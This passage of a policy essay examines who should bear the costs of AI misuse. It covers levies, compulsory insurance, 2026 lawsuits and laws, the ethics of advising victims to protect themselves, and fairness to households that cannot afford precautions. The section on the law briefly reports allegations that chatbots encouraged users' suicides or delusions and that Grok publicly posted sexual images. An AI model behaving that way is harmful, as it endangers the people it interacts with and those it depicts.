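Hay and Spier concluded that a well-chosen tax could discourage excessive use of a dangerous product but would not by itself give manufacturers a reason to make it safer. Under a flat levy on revenue, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay the same rate as one with none. Basing the levy on Friedman's risk measures would not fully solve this, because computing power, size and revenue reflect how large a company is more than how well it prevents misuse. A better levy would charge less to developers whose safeguards withstand independent testing.

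A developer that gives away an open-weight model may have little revenue to tax, even if the model attracts misusers whom other developers refuse. Developers of closed models would then pay for defences against the misuse of their competitors' products. They could reasonably object, although they too profit from the technology and currently decide how much to contribute to defence.

Compulsory insurance is another option. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that insurers could charge careless developers more, which would affect a company sooner than a lawsuit that might never come. But insurers may be unable to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and they usually cap their payouts. Requiring users to buy insurance has the same weakness as residual liability. If insurers cannot tell dangerous users from harmless ones, harmless users pay too much.

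### Where the law stood in late 2026

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Many of the early suits against AI companies concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged their own users' suicides or delusions. Those cases may establish how carefully a developer has to test a model, but they will not settle whether the developer must pay when a user deliberately harms someone else.

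Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI, filed in January 2026, is closer to that question. Even if she wins, the ruling might not help the victim of a criminal who used a model in private, because Grok itself posted such images in public.

In 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot made by Character Technologies was a product, which allowed product liability claims to go ahead. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. A California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and a victim could cite a breach of those duties as evidence of negligence.

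Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regarded AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for all four are still developing. Anat Lior of Drexel University thought the leading developers were often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or adapt a model should bear a share if their choices contribute to the harm. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm sues AI companies and so has an interest in the answer, argued that existing consumer and product law could address much of the problem while Congress is deadlocked.

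A European Union directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI software. A victim of misuse would still have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult if the model did what the criminal asked.

### Whether it is fair to ask victims to protect themselves

Someone who has done nothing wrong has a reasonable complaint if she must give up money, time or freedom because another person might commit a crime. *Benefits, Burdens and Responsibilities*, by the philosophers Duff and Marshall (2000), examines the ethics of situational crime prevention. *Situational Crime Prevention, Advice Giving, and Victim-Blaming* (Holmen, 2024) attributes to them, among other concerns, the worry that such measures can show distrust, and therefore disrespect, towards other citizens. A scientist who has to prove that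 her DNA order is innocent might feel distrusted in this way.

A more common objection is that advice to victims blames them for the crime. People who raise it often assume that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so giving the victim a share reduces the offender's. The philosopher John Kleinig called this the hydraulic model and contrasted it with an accordion model, in which responsibility can stretch to cover more people without anyone having less of it. Holmen defends the accordion model with a case in which three people each stab a man once, and only the three wounds together are enough to kill him. Each attacker is as responsible for the death as if he had attacked alone and other circumstances had made his one blow fatal. Similarly, a shopkeeper can be foolish to leave jewellery by the door without the thief being any less guilty.

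Unlike blame, a financial loss has a fixed total. If a theft costs £1,000, the shares that the thief, the shopkeeper, the insurer and the taxpayer bear must add up to £1,000. Kleinig's distinction therefore answers the complaint about blame but does not determine who should pay. A bank can tell a customer that he should have checked the seller's name and still refund him in full.

Holmen thinks that advice by itself rarely blames anyone, because advice is about future actions and blame is about past ones. When advice carries a threat of blame, he asks whether the demand is reasonable. If shops in a town keep their most expensive goods within easy reach of thieves, for example, the authorities may fairly tell the owners to move them, because this is a small burden and saves police time. But it is unreasonable to tell women to stay out of public places or dress differently to avoid assault,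 even if most women already do so.

This test separates the cases of AI misuse fairly well. It is reasonable to expect a company to close the accounts of people who have left, but less reasonable to expect a small hospital to watch its network day and night unless someone helps to pay for it. A woman told to remove every photograph of herself from the internet would lose a large part of her public life and gain little protection.

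Even reasonable public advice on avoiding a crime may lead people to blame later victims for not following it. Holmen finds little evidence on this for crime in general, but considers it likely for crimes against women, whom many people already blame for being assaulted. He treats it as a strong reason against such advice, though a large enough reduction in harm could outweigh it. For sexual deepfakes, the advice prevents so little harm that the risk of blame seems to outweigh the benefit.

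Victims may also blame themselves. Holmen knows of no study that tests whether prevention advice causes this. Research on victims suggests that regretting an action ("I should have called the bank") does less damage than condemning one's character ("I am gullible"), and that such regret may sometimes help people feel in control again. Banks and police could therefore write warnings about specific actions instead of the kind of person who falls for scams.

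### People who cannot afford protection

Comparing total costs treats a pound lost by a rich household the same as a pound lost by a poor one. Suppose a precaution costs £100 and prevents an expected loss of £300. Every household would gain £200 by taking it, but a household with no savings cannot pay the £100, and it is also the one that might miss the rent if it lost £300. A £100 subsidy would prevent £300 of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile even before counting the greater hardship that the loss causes a poor household.

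An economist might therefore recommend choosing the cheapest precaution first and compensating the people who bear its cost afterwards. This is fair only if the compensation is paid, and the signatories of the open letter on cyber defence committed no money. When nobody has promised to pay, it may be fairer to choose a somewhat more expensive measure that does not depend on what victims can afford. If hardening cost society 150 in total and blocking by banks cost 160, the extra 10 would protect people who could not have afforded to protect themselves.

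Displacement makes the unfairness worse, because households that buy a precaution may divert criminals to those that cannot afford it. Few people would blame a family for locking its door, but a government that recommends or subsidises a precaution is responsible for its effect on everyone. *Situational Crime Prevention and Ethics* argues that even a measure that prevents crime may be ethically unattractive if it harms more people than it benefits. If criminals do switch targets, the government could extend the subsidy to the unprotected households, or protect everyone by spending the money on blocking payments to the criminals.

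Some people could not protect themselves even if they were rich, because no precaution works for them. A scam victim can be repaid, but no payment can undo the harm to a girl whose classmates have seen a fake picture of her. For her, who pays afterwards matters less than whether someone else prevents the picture from being made.
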